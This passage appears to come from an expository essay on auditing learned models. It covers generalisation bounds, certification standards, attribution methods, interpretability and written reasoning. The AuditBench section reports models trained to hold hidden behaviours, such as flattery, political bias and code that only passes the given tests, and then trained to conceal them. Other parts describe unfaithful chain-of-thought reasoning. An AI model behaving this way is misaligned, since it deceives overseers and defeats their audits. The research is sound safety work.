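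These theorems only rule out bounds that are tight in every case, so they do not contradict the successful bounds for particular networks. A file-size bound, for example, is reasonably tight when a model fits the data and compresses well. Gastpar and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers state which data sources or algorithms a bound is meant for. They acknowledge that other researchers may not consider it important for a bound to be tight in every case, and that it is debatable which published bounds their theorems cover.

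The theorems also do not apply to held-out data, because fresh cases provide information that the training set lacks. An auditor who applies Hoeffding's inequality to 10,000 fresh cases gets a far tighter guarantee than any of the training-data bounds above. Researchers pursue those bounds mainly to explain why training works. Ebtekar and colleagues think it is still unclear whether such explanations apply to practical networks.

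### Fragile measures

A quantity that explains generalisation should change when generalisation does and otherwise stay roughly constant. Zhang and Louis (2025) argue in *Position* that many published measures fail this requirement. They call a measure fragile if small changes in training alter it drastically but hardly affect the network's performance.

One of their tests used the path norm, which combines the products of the weights along every path from input to output. They trained ResNet-50 on pictures of clothing and changed only the optimiser or the learning rate. Test error barely changed, but the path norm did:

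| Optimiser and learning rate | Path norm with few training examples | Trend with more examples |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum, 0.01 | About 100,000 | Falls steadily |
| Adam, 0.01 | About 0.1 | Irregular |
| Adam, 0.001 | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | Falls by four orders of magnitude |

A second test tracked the measures during training. Once the networks had fitted all their training data, the path norm slowly fell with SGD but kept rising with Adam at a learning rate of 0.01. A third test varied the difficulty of the data. A well-regarded PAC-Bayes measure gave almost the same values for handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, although the networks made many more errors on the photographs.

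Networks with equal test error can still behave differently in use, so a measure that varies between them might reflect a real difference. Zhang and Louis rule this out for some measures. In certain networks, multiplying the weights by a constant leaves every prediction unchanged. They proved that a suitable learning-rate schedule can inflate the weights of such a network during training without changing the function it computes at any step. Measures based on the size of the weights can then grow by orders of magnitude.

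They also criticise compression bounds such as the 16.6% bound on CIFAR-10. The compressed network's error on the training data was large and rose towards its test error as the training set grew, while the complexity term stayed almost flat. Most of the bound therefore came from the measured training error, so it gives little insight into why the original network generalised. The bound is still valid for the compressed network.

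The bound based on the probability that random weights fit the data did much better in these tests. It ranked the datasets correctly and rose smoothly as the researchers corrupted more labels. However, Zhang and Louis calculated it with a Gaussian process approximation, which cannot reflect the choice of optimiser or the features a network learns during training.

### Assumptions behind the guarantees

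All these bounds assume that the cases a model is used on come from the same source as the data. For example, a bound for the model that predicted pneumonia deaths would not cover asthma patients whom a hospital sent home instead of treating in intensive care.

The cases must also be independent, or the proof must account for how they depend on one another, as in the work of Finzi and colleagues. Suppose 10,000 test images are frames from 100 video clips, and the frames within each clip are nearly identical. The test then contains about as much information as 100 independent cases, so the margin at 99% confidence is 15 percentage points instead of 1.5.

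The bounds limit only average error. If a model gets 0.5% of 10,000 independent test cases wrong, Hoeffding's inequality puts its true error below about 2%. That bound is compatible with the model being wrong about every member of a group that makes up 1% of cases. A developer can test that group separately, but only after deciding that it matters.

A bound also does not identify the features a model uses. The countable-hypothesis bound depends only on the training error, the number of examples, the confidence level and the prior weight of the hypothesis. In the two-sensor machine, the weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all have zero training error and take about the same number of bits to store, so they have about the same bound even though they rely on different sensors.

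## The argument that learned behaviour cannot be audited by explicit reasoning

A bound on average error does not identify the rule a model follows, so a safety auditor may want to examine the rule itself. One argument holds that explicit reasoning cannot do this for learned behaviour. It has four premises:

1. An audit by explicit reasoning traces each behaviour of a system to a requirement, by steps that a reviewer can follow.
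2. Where developers use learning, they usually have no complete specification, and examples stand in for it.
3. The step from examples to unseen cases is not deductive and rests on an inductive bias.
4. In large models, nobody can state the bias or the learned rule in terms that a reviewer can follow.

The argument's conclusion is that an audit by explicit reasoning cannot establish that a large learned model is safe on cases it has not seen. The model may still be safe, and some other kind of evidence might justify relying on it.

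### Tracing behaviour to requirements

Audits of aircraft software are a good example of what the argument means by an audit. Under DO-178C, the main standard for such software, developers keep records that link requirements to the design, code and tests, and back again, as *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) describes. The software requirements must also be traceable to the system requirements, an objective listed in the checklist in *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025). Following the links forward reveals requirements that nobody has implemented, and following them backward reveals code that serves no requirement.

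Each part of the hand-written rule for the two-sensor machine is easy to trace to a requirement. "Double it" makes the output twice the measured quantity, and "take the larger reading" keeps this true even if one sensor has failed. In a learned model with weights (2, 0), no part meets the requirement about failed sensors. The second weight may be 0 only because of where training started.

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) describes the same break in aviation. A network's behaviour comes from its training process and weights, and the requirements document specifies neither. The paper also cites non-deterministic outputs as a cause, but these are not the main obstacle, because a trained network can run without randomness. *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), which advises the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation, notes that all computer-based systems are strictly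 deterministic. Their behaviour looks probabilistic when large groups of inputs, such as all images of traffic lights, are considered together.

Once the weights are fixed, engineers can still check that an aircraft's computer carries out exactly the arithmetic the weights specify. A planned aviation standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983, has one cycle for designing and validating a model and another for implementing and verifying it on the target hardware, according to *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025). The standard draws extensively on existing ones such as DO-178C, but those do not link the requirements to the weights.

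### Products that pass without such an audit

People rely on many things that nobody has audited by explicit reasoning. Regulators approve drugs largely on the results of clinical trials, sometimes without knowing how a drug works, and engineers rate a batch of steel by breaking samples.

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021) points out that certified aircraft also contain components of this kind. One is the Kalman filter, which estimates an aircraft's position by combining a model of its motion with noisy measurements. Its behaviour depends on measured statistics as well as on code, so checking the code is not enough. A standard written for this one function prescribes the type and number of tests, based on detailed knowledge of satellite errors and atmospheric effects. Another is the off-the-shelf processor, which is so complex that certifiers treat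 it partly as a black box. They consider how long and how widely people have used it, whether the rate of newly discovered faults is falling, and how the aircraft's software performs on it in tests.

These cases show that assurance can come from sources other than explicit reasoning, but they do not refute the argument, which is only about explicit reasoning. Delseny and colleagues also doubt that the same evidence would be available for learned components. A Kalman filter has few inputs and contains a physical model, and a processor has a strictly defined set of instructions and a long record of use in many products. A network built for one task on one aircraft would usually lack these advantages.

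The UK's nuclear rules require both kinds of evidence: excellent production of safety software, from the specification to the commissioned system, and independent checks of the result. According to ONR's report, it is unclear how either requirement would apply to machine learning. For example, the rules call for "complete, and preferably diverse" checking of the finished software, which is hard to interpret when there are too many possible inputs to sample adequately.

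### The missing specification

ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electronic systems in cars, assumes that engineers have completely specified a component's safety requirements and can verify each stage of the design against the one before. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, argue that this assumption fails for tasks such as recognising pedestrians, because people can define "pedestrian" only partly by rules and also need examples.

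A training set cannot replace a specification, because it covers only the examples in it, while a specification covers a whole set of cases, possibly an infinite one. The examples may not be representative, and they often include few of the dangerous situations, because these are rare. Successful training also doesn't count as verification, because training selects the model to fit those same examples.

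Delseny and colleagues suggest that one could treat the training data as detailed requirements. On that view, 10,000 labelled photographs are 10,000 requirements, each about one photograph, and none applies to the next photograph the camera takes. ONR's report also raises the problem of how to check a specification that exists only in training data.

Salay and Czarnecki estimated how much of ISO 26262 depends on having a specification and a readable model. They reviewed the standard's verification and testing methods, giving highly recommended methods twice the weight of recommended ones. The table shows the weighted share that remains usable.

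| Situation | Verification methods | Testing methods |
|---|---|---|
| No specification, but a readable model | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, but an unreadable model | 26% | 97% |

A network that recognises pedestrians has neither a specification nor a readable rule, so at most 26% of the verification methods and 52% of the testing methods in a standard written for ordinary software can still be applied to it. These figures do not measure how much less safe the network is, since new methods might replace some of those lost.

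The lack of a specification also affects methods designed for machine learning. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* calls it a persistent bottleneck, because formal proof needs a property to prove, testing needs a criterion for passing, and monitoring during use needs a condition to watch for.

Partial specifications are still possible. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (Mohseni, Yu and colleagues, 2022) describes two common ways to get closer to a full one: specifying what the training data must cover, and splitting a large task into smaller ones. Engineers can also write down some properties of correct behaviour without defining a pedestrian. For example, they might require that a detector never report a person ten metres tall, or that slightly brightening an image never make a detected person disappear. An auditor could reason about those properties,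 but a detector that never finds anyone would satisfy both.

Ordinary specifications have gaps too. MIRI's essay on transparency quotes a warning from 1993 that formal methods are only as sound as the specifier's ability to anticipate the conditions of use. The premise about missing specifications is therefore a matter of degree. It is strongest for tasks such as perception and language, where developers turned to learning because they could not write the rules.

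### Induction in ordinary engineering

Ordinary engineering also relies on induction, so an inductive step does not by itself make a system impossible to audit. *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations* (Habaraduwa, 2024) argues that the problem of induction affects linear regression and decision trees as much as neural networks. Good scientific explanations, by contrast, can extend to conditions nobody has sampled. For example, general relativity predicted black holes before anyone had observed one.

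Habaraduwa illustrates the difference with the asteroid Ceres. In 1801 Giuseppe Piazzi observed it 22 times before losing it in the glare of the Sun. Carl Friedrich Gauss then predicted its later position by fitting an equation with six adjustable numbers to those observations. Habaraduwa treats this as prediction without explanation, but the equation came from Kepler's laws of planetary motion, which astronomers had already tested on the planets. Gauss's inductive bias was therefore written down and supported by independent evidence, so a reviewer could have followed and challenged the step from the observations to a future position.

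An auditor can also check a learned rule without examining how training produced it. Suppose the model has weights (2, 0) and, as before, at most one sensor fails and a failed sensor reads 0. If the true quantity is v, the model outputs 0 when the first sensor has failed and 2v otherwise, so it violates the requirement for every positive v when the first sensor fails. This is a complete audit of a trained model by explicit reasoning, and the model fails it. If training had instead produced the rule "double the larger reading", the proof for the hand-written version would apply unchanged.

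Induction therefore blocks an audit by explicit reasoning only when the auditor has to rely on the training as the reason to expect correct behaviour. That happens when there is no specification to check the learned rule against, or when nobody can read the rule.

### Weights that anyone can record

Developers can record every weight, gradient and training example, so large networks are arguably hard to audit because of their complexity rather than hidden information. But a complete record does not give a reviewer an argument to follow. Reading 7 billion weights at one per second would take about 220 years, and the reader would still not know what the weights do together.

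Some conventional programs are also too long for one person to read. Engineers divide them into modules with separate requirements so that different reviewers can check different parts. Networks are not divided this way. MIRI's essay quotes a description of a network's behaviour as "scattered across its weights and links".

ONR's 2021 report says that understanding a system can mean either knowing why it took an action or being able to predict what it will do with a given input. It judged that neither was feasible for most commercial AI products at the time. Anyone with a copy of a network can find its output for one input by running it. Predicting its output for inputs nobody has run is hard, because the output can change abruptly for inputs that lie between two test cases, even if both gave correct results.

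The premise that nobody can read the learned rule reflects current knowledge, and research could make it false. Mohseni and colleagues report that many researchers have tried to restore traceability with methods for interpreting networks. They add that nobody has shown these methods to be complete enough to do this, and that designers mainly use them to improve their models.

### Readable models where the stakes are high

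The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin proposed in 2019 that people use readable models for high-stakes decisions, instead of using opaque ones and trying to explain them afterwards. Many different models can be about equally accurate on the same data, and a readable one may be among them, which gives the proposal some support. An auditor could then spot dangerous patterns like the one in the pneumonia model's graph for asthma.

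One reply is that readable models are not accurate enough for some tasks. The survey of methods by Delseny and colleagues describes linear models as easy to interpret but poor at complex problems with many inputs, and neural networks as effective on such problems. This limitation is serious for photographs and speech, but it matters much less for hospital records or credit applications, where each column already has a meaning.

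Habaraduwa also objects that a readable model may still not explain its subject well. A decision tree shows the value of a feature at which it splits patients into two groups, but not why the feature matters or whether it causes the outcome. This is right, but an auditor often doesn't need that explanation. The asthma graph showed clinicians how the model would handle patients with asthma, even though it didn't explain what causes death from pneumonia.

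A model's readability also depends on its size and on whether its parts mean anything to a person. MIRI's essay notes that a Bayesian network, usually a readable kind of model, may be no more transparent than a large neural network if it has hundreds of nodes that match no human concept.

A readable model doesn't supply the missing specification either. Salay and Czarnecki estimate that about half of the standard's verification and testing methods would still be unusable. But they add that people can sometimes find faults without a specification. Someone reading the logic of a pedestrian detector could recognise bad reasoning, because everyone knows what pedestrians look like. Few people know as much about, say, which molecules are toxic.

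### The argument applied to the three families

The argument fails for a regression model with a few meaningful features and a specification to check it against, as the audit of the weights (2, 0) shows. Without a specification, an auditor can still work out what the model will do but may not be able to say whether it is right. With thousands of correlated features, the formula and the penalty are still explicit, but an auditor can no longer follow how the weights combine.

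Among Bayesian methods, the result depends on what the probabilities describe. Salay and Czarnecki consider Bayesian networks readable because each node can stand for a concept that people already use, such as temperature or type of precipitation. (These are different from Bayesian neural networks, which place probabilities on weights.) A small Bayesian network for the two-sensor machine might have one node for whether a sensor has failed and one for whether the readings disagree. Suppose that a sensor has failed on 1% of occasions, that the readings then disagree 90% of the time, and that they disagree 0.1% of the time when both sensors work. If they disagree, the probability of a failure is

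0.01 · 0.9 / (0.01 · 0.9 + 0.99 · 0.001) = 0.90

An auditor can compare each of these numbers with maintenance records. If the records show failures on only 0.1% of occasions, the answer falls to 0.47, and the auditor can trace the whole change to one assumption. The auditor cannot check a prior on millions of network weights in this way, because nobody can see what it implies about behaviour.

The argument is aimed mainly at neural networks, but how well it applies also depends on a model's size and task. Mohseni and colleagues note that shallow models of simple sensor data do not pose the same verification problems as models of images. Researchers have proved that some small networks have specified properties for every input in a given range.

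| Model and task | Can people specify the task? | Can a reviewer follow the bias and the rule? | Does the argument hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression with a few meaningful features | Sometimes | Yes | Not if there is a specification, otherwise in part |
| Regression with thousands of correlated features | Seldom | The bias, but hardly the rule | In part |
| Small Bayesian network with familiar concepts as nodes | Sometimes | Yes | Not if there is a specification, otherwise in part |
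| Bayesian neural network for images | No | No, although the prior is written down | In full |
| Small neural network for a narrow numerical task | Sometimes | No, but some properties are provable | In part |
| Large neural network for images or language | No | No | In full |

The table shows that whether a model can be audited by explicit reasoning depends on more than its family. A small neural network with a precise task may be easier to audit than a very large regression model without one.

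### A narrower conclusion

The argument shows only that no one can at present establish, by explicit reasoning alone, that a large network will behave safely on unseen cases when nobody can fully specify its task. That is weaker than the claim that no one can audit learned systems. Delseny and colleagues, for instance, define auditability as the extent to which outsiders can independently examine how developers built and verified a system. An auditor can do that for a network of any size by inspecting the data collection, training records and tests.

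Explicit reasoning can also cover the system around a learned component. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes that a learned controller should keep control only while a monitor confirms that stated safety conditions hold. Otherwise, a simpler controller that engineers have verified as safe takes over.

Such a design can help with the two-sensor machine. Suppose the machine must now either give the correct output or stop, and engineers add a monitor that stops it whenever the readings differ. If both sensors work, both read v, and any pair of weights that sums to 2 gives 2v. If one has failed, the readings are v and 0. The machine then stops if v is positive, and if v is 0, it outputs 0, which is correct. This argument holds for every value of v and every pair of weights that fits the training data, so the auditor does not need to know which pair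 training selected.

A drawback of this protection is that the machine now stops in cases where the hand-written rule would have kept working. The protection also covers only problems that the monitor can detect. If a car's perception network leaves a pedestrian out of its description of the scene, a planner that uses that description can follow every rule and still hit the pedestrian. A monitor that relies on the same description would not detect the omission.

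## Explanations and inspection of a model's internals

The case against auditing large networks by explicit reasoning depends on the premise that nobody can read the rule a network has learned. Researchers have tried several ways around this. Attribution methods score how much each input feature contributed to an output. Mechanistic interpretability is the search for the parts of a network that carry out a computation. Language models can also write out their reasoning before they answer. By Bloomfield and Rushby's test for evidence, an explanation of any of these kinds supports a claim about a model only if the explanation would probably have looked different had the claim been false.

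### SHAP and Integrated Gradients

The simplest attribution method is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes with each feature at the given input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, two of the most widely used methods, instead compare the input with a baseline, such as an all-black image or the average of the training data.

SHAP starts from the baseline and switches the features to their actual values one at a time. A feature's score is the change in output when its turn comes, averaged over all possible orders. Integrated Gradients moves all the features together, in a straight line from the baseline b to the input x, and adds up the gradient along the way:

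score of feature j = (xj − bj) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xj (b + α(x − b)) dα

SHAP and Integrated Gradients give different scores for the two-sensor machine's hand-written rule, "double the larger reading", when the readings are 3 and 2 and the baseline is (0, 0). SHAP averages each sensor's contribution over the two orders in which the readings can change from the baseline. If the first sensor's reading changes first, it raises the output from 0 to 6 and the second adds nothing. In the other order, the second raises the output to 4 and the first adds 2. The SHAP scores are therefore (6 + 2)/2 = 4 for the first sensor and (0 + 4)/2 = 2 for the second. Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from (0, 0) to (3, 2), where the first reading is always the larger. The gradient is therefore always (2, 0), and the scores are 6 and 0.

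| Model, with readings (3, 2) | SHAP | Integrated Gradients | Output if the first sensor then fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double the larger reading | 4, 2 | 6, 0 | 4 |
| Weights (2, 0) | 6, 0 | 6, 0 | 0 |

Integrated Gradients gives both models the same scores, although only one of them still works when the first sensor fails. SHAP distinguishes these two models, but it doesn't distinguish the hand-written rule from the linear model with weights (1, 1). When both readings are 3, it gives scores of 3 and 3 for each. If the second sensor then fails, the rule still outputs 6, while the linear model outputs 3.

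### An impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that the problem is general. Their theorem covers every method with two properties, both of which SHAP and Integrated Gradients have:

- Completeness: the scores add up to the model's output minus its average output on the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's score is the one it would get from its own function alone.

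A model with one feature shows how these properties can make a score misleading. Completeness fixes the score at f(x) − f(b), whatever the method. Let x be 3 and b be 0. The model 2x gets a score of 6, and its output rises as x increases. A second model outputs 0 at x = 0 and has a slope of 4 until x reaches 2, then a slope of −2. It also outputs 6 at x = 3 and gets the same score, but raising x now lowers its output. A loan applicant who saw the positive score and increased that feature would be worse off. By linearity, the same can happen with any feature in an additive model.

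The theorem has conditions. The feature must vary continuously around the input, and the baseline must include values outside the range of changes that the user is asking about. The class of models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it, which neural networks of moderate size can do. Then any test that uses only the attribution scores to tell two kinds of local behaviour apart satisfies

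specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Here sensitivity is the probability of detecting the behaviour in question, and specificity is the probability of not raising a false alarm, each measured on the model for which it is lowest. Tossing a coin without examining the model gives 0.5 on both, which reaches the limit.

This is a worst-case result, and training might never produce the models in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, changed single features by up to 10% of their range and checked whether the scores predicted how the output responded. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and similar local methods did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method was clearly better than guessing on images. All the methods work for linear models.

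Bilodeau and colleagues point out that users can get a reliable answer by querying the model directly. Suppose the output never changes by more than the feature does, and an auditor wants to know whether changing the feature by up to 5% can shift the output by at least 1%. According to their formula, each random query has at least a 40% chance of revealing such an effect, so five queries have at least a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) and never give a false alarm. For ten features that may change together, such as the pixels of a watermark, about 20,000 queries give a more than 90% chance of detection. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so 20 features would need about 200 million.

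In the two-sensor machine, one query with readings (3, 0) shows what happens when the second sensor fails, but someone has to think of that failure before making the query.

### Shortcuts that the auditor does not suspect

Attribution would be more valuable if it revealed shortcuts that nobody had thought to test for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether it can, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They added an artificial signal (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. To confirm that a model relied on the signal, they added it to images that the model had put in other classes. This switched the prediction to the signal's class more than 85% of the time in models that counted as relying on it, and less than 10% of the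 time in normal models.

The researchers then compared heat maps, which colour each pixel by its attribution score. They class similarity as weak from 0.2 to 0.4, moderate from 0.5 to 0.7 and high above 0.75. The table gives the results for hand X-rays with the hospital tag.

| Heat maps compared | Similarity, range over four methods |
|---|---|
| Model that relies on the tag, tagged image, against a map showing only the tag | 0.65 to 0.81 |
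| Normal model, tagged image, against the same map | 0.46 to 0.61 |
| The two models on an untagged image | 0.35 to 0.75 |

An auditor who already suspects the tag can use these maps to confirm it, though they also highlight the tag somewhat when the model does not use it. An auditor who does not know about the tag may have only untagged images, as in the last row. The researchers conclude that the maps do not alert the auditor in that case. Three of the four methods scored below 0.4 there, which is weak similarity on the researchers' scale, so the maps from the two models did differ, but they could not highlight a tag that was not in the image. With the blurred background, every method performed poorly even when the researchers knew what to look for.

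A study tested whether explanations helped people. It had 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Half the groups received a warning that the model might rely on spurious signals. The table gives median ratings.

| Participants saw | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Model with shortcut, no warning | Model with shortcut, warning |
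|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Scores for named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Without a warning, explanations lowered the median rating for the faulty model from 4 to 3, but participants rejected the model only when they had both a warning and scores for named concepts. Scoring concepts this way requires someone to name the suspicious concept first.

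Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reply that explanations contain more information than people can see. For each of three artificial signals, they trained 100 image classifiers that relied on the signal and 100 that did not. They then used explanations from 70 models of each kind to train another classifier to tell, from a single explanation, whether the model it came from relied on the signal. Given heat maps from the remaining models, this classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one dataset of simple shapes and at least 98% of the time on another. On the second dataset, it did almost as well with images that had no signal and belonged to other classes, where people could see nothing unusual.

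This shows that the information exists, at least for small pictures of shapes. To extract it, the researchers needed 140 models whose reliance on that signal they already knew. An auditor looking for an unsuspected shortcut doesn't have such a collection.

### Concepts as directions

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network by its internal parts. Individual units, or neurons, are the obvious parts to start with, but a neuron seldom corresponds to one human concept. Training only lowers the loss, which does not require a separate neuron for each concept. A network can also represent more concepts than it has neurons if few of them occur at once.

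For example, two neurons can represent three concepts:

| Concept present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| C | −0.5 | −0.87 |

Neuron 1 responds to all three concepts, so it has no single meaning. But each concept has its own direction in the plane of the two activations. A later layer can check for concept B by calculating −0.5·(neuron 1) + 0.87·(neuron 2), which is about 1 if B is present and −0.5 if A or C is. This still works when two concepts occur together, because the equivalent calculation for each concept gives a positive result only for the two that are present. When all three occur, the activations cancel out and the information about which concepts are present is lost.

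Researchers therefore look for directions, often with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a long list. It needs no labels, but someone then has to work out what each direction means, and the concept an auditor cares about may not be on the list. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) start from the concept instead. They label prompts, sometimes as few as 64, by whether the concept is present, and use the average gradient outer product to find the directions in each layer that best predict the label. Using a small Llama model, their detector recognised hallucinated answers (ones with invented content) with 94% accuracy on one benchmark and 68% on another, compared with 65% and 67% for GPT-4o.

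A direction in a model's activations that predicts a concept might not affect the model's output. To check, Beaglehole and colleagues add the direction to the activations while the model writes. The text changes to match the concept, for instance into Shakespearean English, which is evidence that the direction affects the output. However, the method finds only concepts that someone has specified in advance.

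### Whether an internal explanation is unique

Explaining a whole behaviour requires identifying a circuit, a set of connected parts of the model that together produce the behaviour. Researchers usually test a proposed circuit by disabling everything else and checking whether the behaviour remains, or by disabling the circuit and checking whether the behaviour disappears.

A network can contain more than one circuit that reproduces its behaviour. Suppose a network contains two copies of a calculation and outputs the larger result. Either copy alone reproduces the network's behaviour, so a report could present either as the explanation. If an engineer then removes only the reported copy to stop an unwanted behaviour, the other copy will still produce it.

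*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) shows that multiple valid explanations are common in networks small enough for researchers to list every candidate. Several circuits reproduced a network's behaviour without error, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. Several algorithms also matched the network's internal computation perfectly under the standard causal test, and one algorithm could match several parts of the network.

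Results for toy networks might not carry over to large ones. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) examined language models from three families as they answered ordinary questions, testing every subset of the group of neurons that an analysis would normally report. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Disabling neurons by setting their activations to zero also led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing the activations with values from another input.

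*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) examines the use of circuit-level explanations as filed evidence rather than published research. It concludes that such evidence does not hold up under other, equally defensible choices of analysis. The competing circuits in the study were also not functionally interchangeable, so an auditor cannot treat them as different descriptions of one mechanism.

An auditor could rely only on what all the successful circuits have in common, as Fisher and colleagues did for sets of equally good models. But the number of possible circuits grows too quickly to test them all. A group of 20 neurons has about a million subsets, and a group of 300 has more than 10⁹⁰. A circuit that passes its tests is still good evidence about the tested inputs, but its behaviour on other inputs is as uncertain as that of a model that has passed a held-out test.

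### Representations that a model can put into words

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and other Anthropic researchers published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how much each internal activation affects the model's later output, averaged over many contexts. MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that this identifies the concepts a model is "poised to verbalize", whether or not it mentions them.

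The researchers compare these representations to the global workspace, a proposed mechanism in the brain that makes a small part of its activity available for report and deliberate reasoning. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) contrasts a plan for where to go shopping, which is available in this way, with the control of posture, which is unconscious. Hugging Face's *J-Space* independently explains the method and reproduces a small example on an open model.

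The lens could help an auditor notice a concept that influences a model's answer without appearing in it. It gives much less information about the automatic processing outside the workspace, which makes up most of the computation according to MindBlog, so it might not show a shortcut that a language model used there. The lens is also an average, like the average gradient outer product, so it could miss a response to a rare trigger word.

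### Written reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps are the easiest kind of explanation to read, but the model generates them as output, just as it generates the answer. The network produces each word by passing activations through its layers, and these calculations can determine the answer before the text reaches it. Training that rewards correct answers does not require the text to describe those calculations, and rewarding convincing explanations may even favour text that describes a more respectable method than the one the network used.

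Suppose a language model controls the two-sensor machine. Both sensors read 3, and the model writes "the readings agree, so I add them" and outputs 6, but internally it has doubled the first reading. The explanation matches the output while both sensors work. If the second sensor failed and read 0, a reviewer who believed the explanation would expect an output of 3, but the machine would output 6.

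Reviewers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by replacing a correct intermediate result with a wrong one. If the answer stays the same, the model did not depend on that step. A changed answer shows that the step had an effect, although the written reasoning may still leave out other influences.

Written reasoning is more informative when a problem takes many steps. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many calculations it can do in sequence for one word. To solve a problem that needs more steps, the model must write intermediate results in its text, where a reviewer can see them if they are in a form people understand. Developers cannot assume that this reasoning will remain easy to follow. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview of its GPT-6 Astra model reports a substantial decrease in how well the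 model's written reasoning can be monitored.

### AuditBench

The most direct test of these tools is to give them to an auditor and see whether they help find a known fault. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) did this in *AuditBench* with 56 language models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. One model flattered users, another subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

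For each behaviour, the researchers trained some models on conversations that demonstrated it and others on documents that described it. When asked about the behaviour, many of the resulting models gave answers that revealed it, so the researchers trained them not to. One method used only examples of answers that revealed nothing, while the other, KTO, also penalised earlier answers that had revealed the behaviour. Combining the two methods at each stage gave four models per behaviour, or 56 models for the 14 behaviours.

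The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

| Tool, in addition to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text outside the chat format, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
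| Continuing from a given opening, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations run by another auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools do not inspect the model's internals. They depended on a helper program that generated varied prompts. Without that program, the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat, partly because the auditor seldom used them well.

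Tools that read or changed activations helped in some cases. Among models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For one model that was biased against AI regulation, a sparse autoencoder raised successes from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16 by revealing features related to government and regulation, but a prompting tool reached 15 in 16.

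Evidence from inside a model did not always lead to the right conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about code and missed the behaviour. The tool meant to increase honesty made models admit to faults they did not have, so the auditor investigated problems that did not exist.

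The auditor's success rate depended heavily on the training method. Averaged over all the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of runs on document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, and in 22.2% of runs on models trained on conversations and then with KTO. On the second group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

Even the successes were counted leniently, because a real auditor would still have to find out which of the ten guesses was right. A human auditor or a stronger model might use the same tools better, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the way tools are presented to matter less as auditing models improve.

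### Whether the test models are realistic

A further objection is that models with deliberately trained-in faults may be unusually easy to read. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 models fine-tuned on narrow subjects. They ran unrelated web text through each model and its original version, and averaged the difference in activations over the first few words. They translated this difference into related words, and added it to the fine-tuned model's activations to see what the model would write.

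One model had learned to prefer cats after training only on sequences of numbers. The words related to its activation difference included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". An auditing program that had the activation differences and could send the models up to five prompts identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning for 91% of the 33 models. Without the differences, the best result was 39%, even with 50 prompts.

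This is a strong result for inspecting internals, but Minder and colleagues present it mainly as a warning about the test models, because they think the traces are a form of overfitting. When every training example has the same theme, a model can lower its loss by representing that theme even when the text is about something else. Mixing in an equal amount of unrelated text made the traces too weak for the auditing program to identify the theme reliably. The broad training that turns a language model into a chatbot left few traces or none.

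Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their models easier to audit than models whose faults arise in ordinary training. It may also help explain their results. The document-trained models learned their behaviour from 40,000 documents on one theme, whereas half of the conversations used to train the other models were ordinary ones, similar to the mixture that weakened the traces. If this explanation is right, the models that were harder to audit probably give a better idea of how hard a commercial system would be to audit, though Sheshadri and colleagues caution that nobody yet knows which kind of training best reproduces that difficulty.

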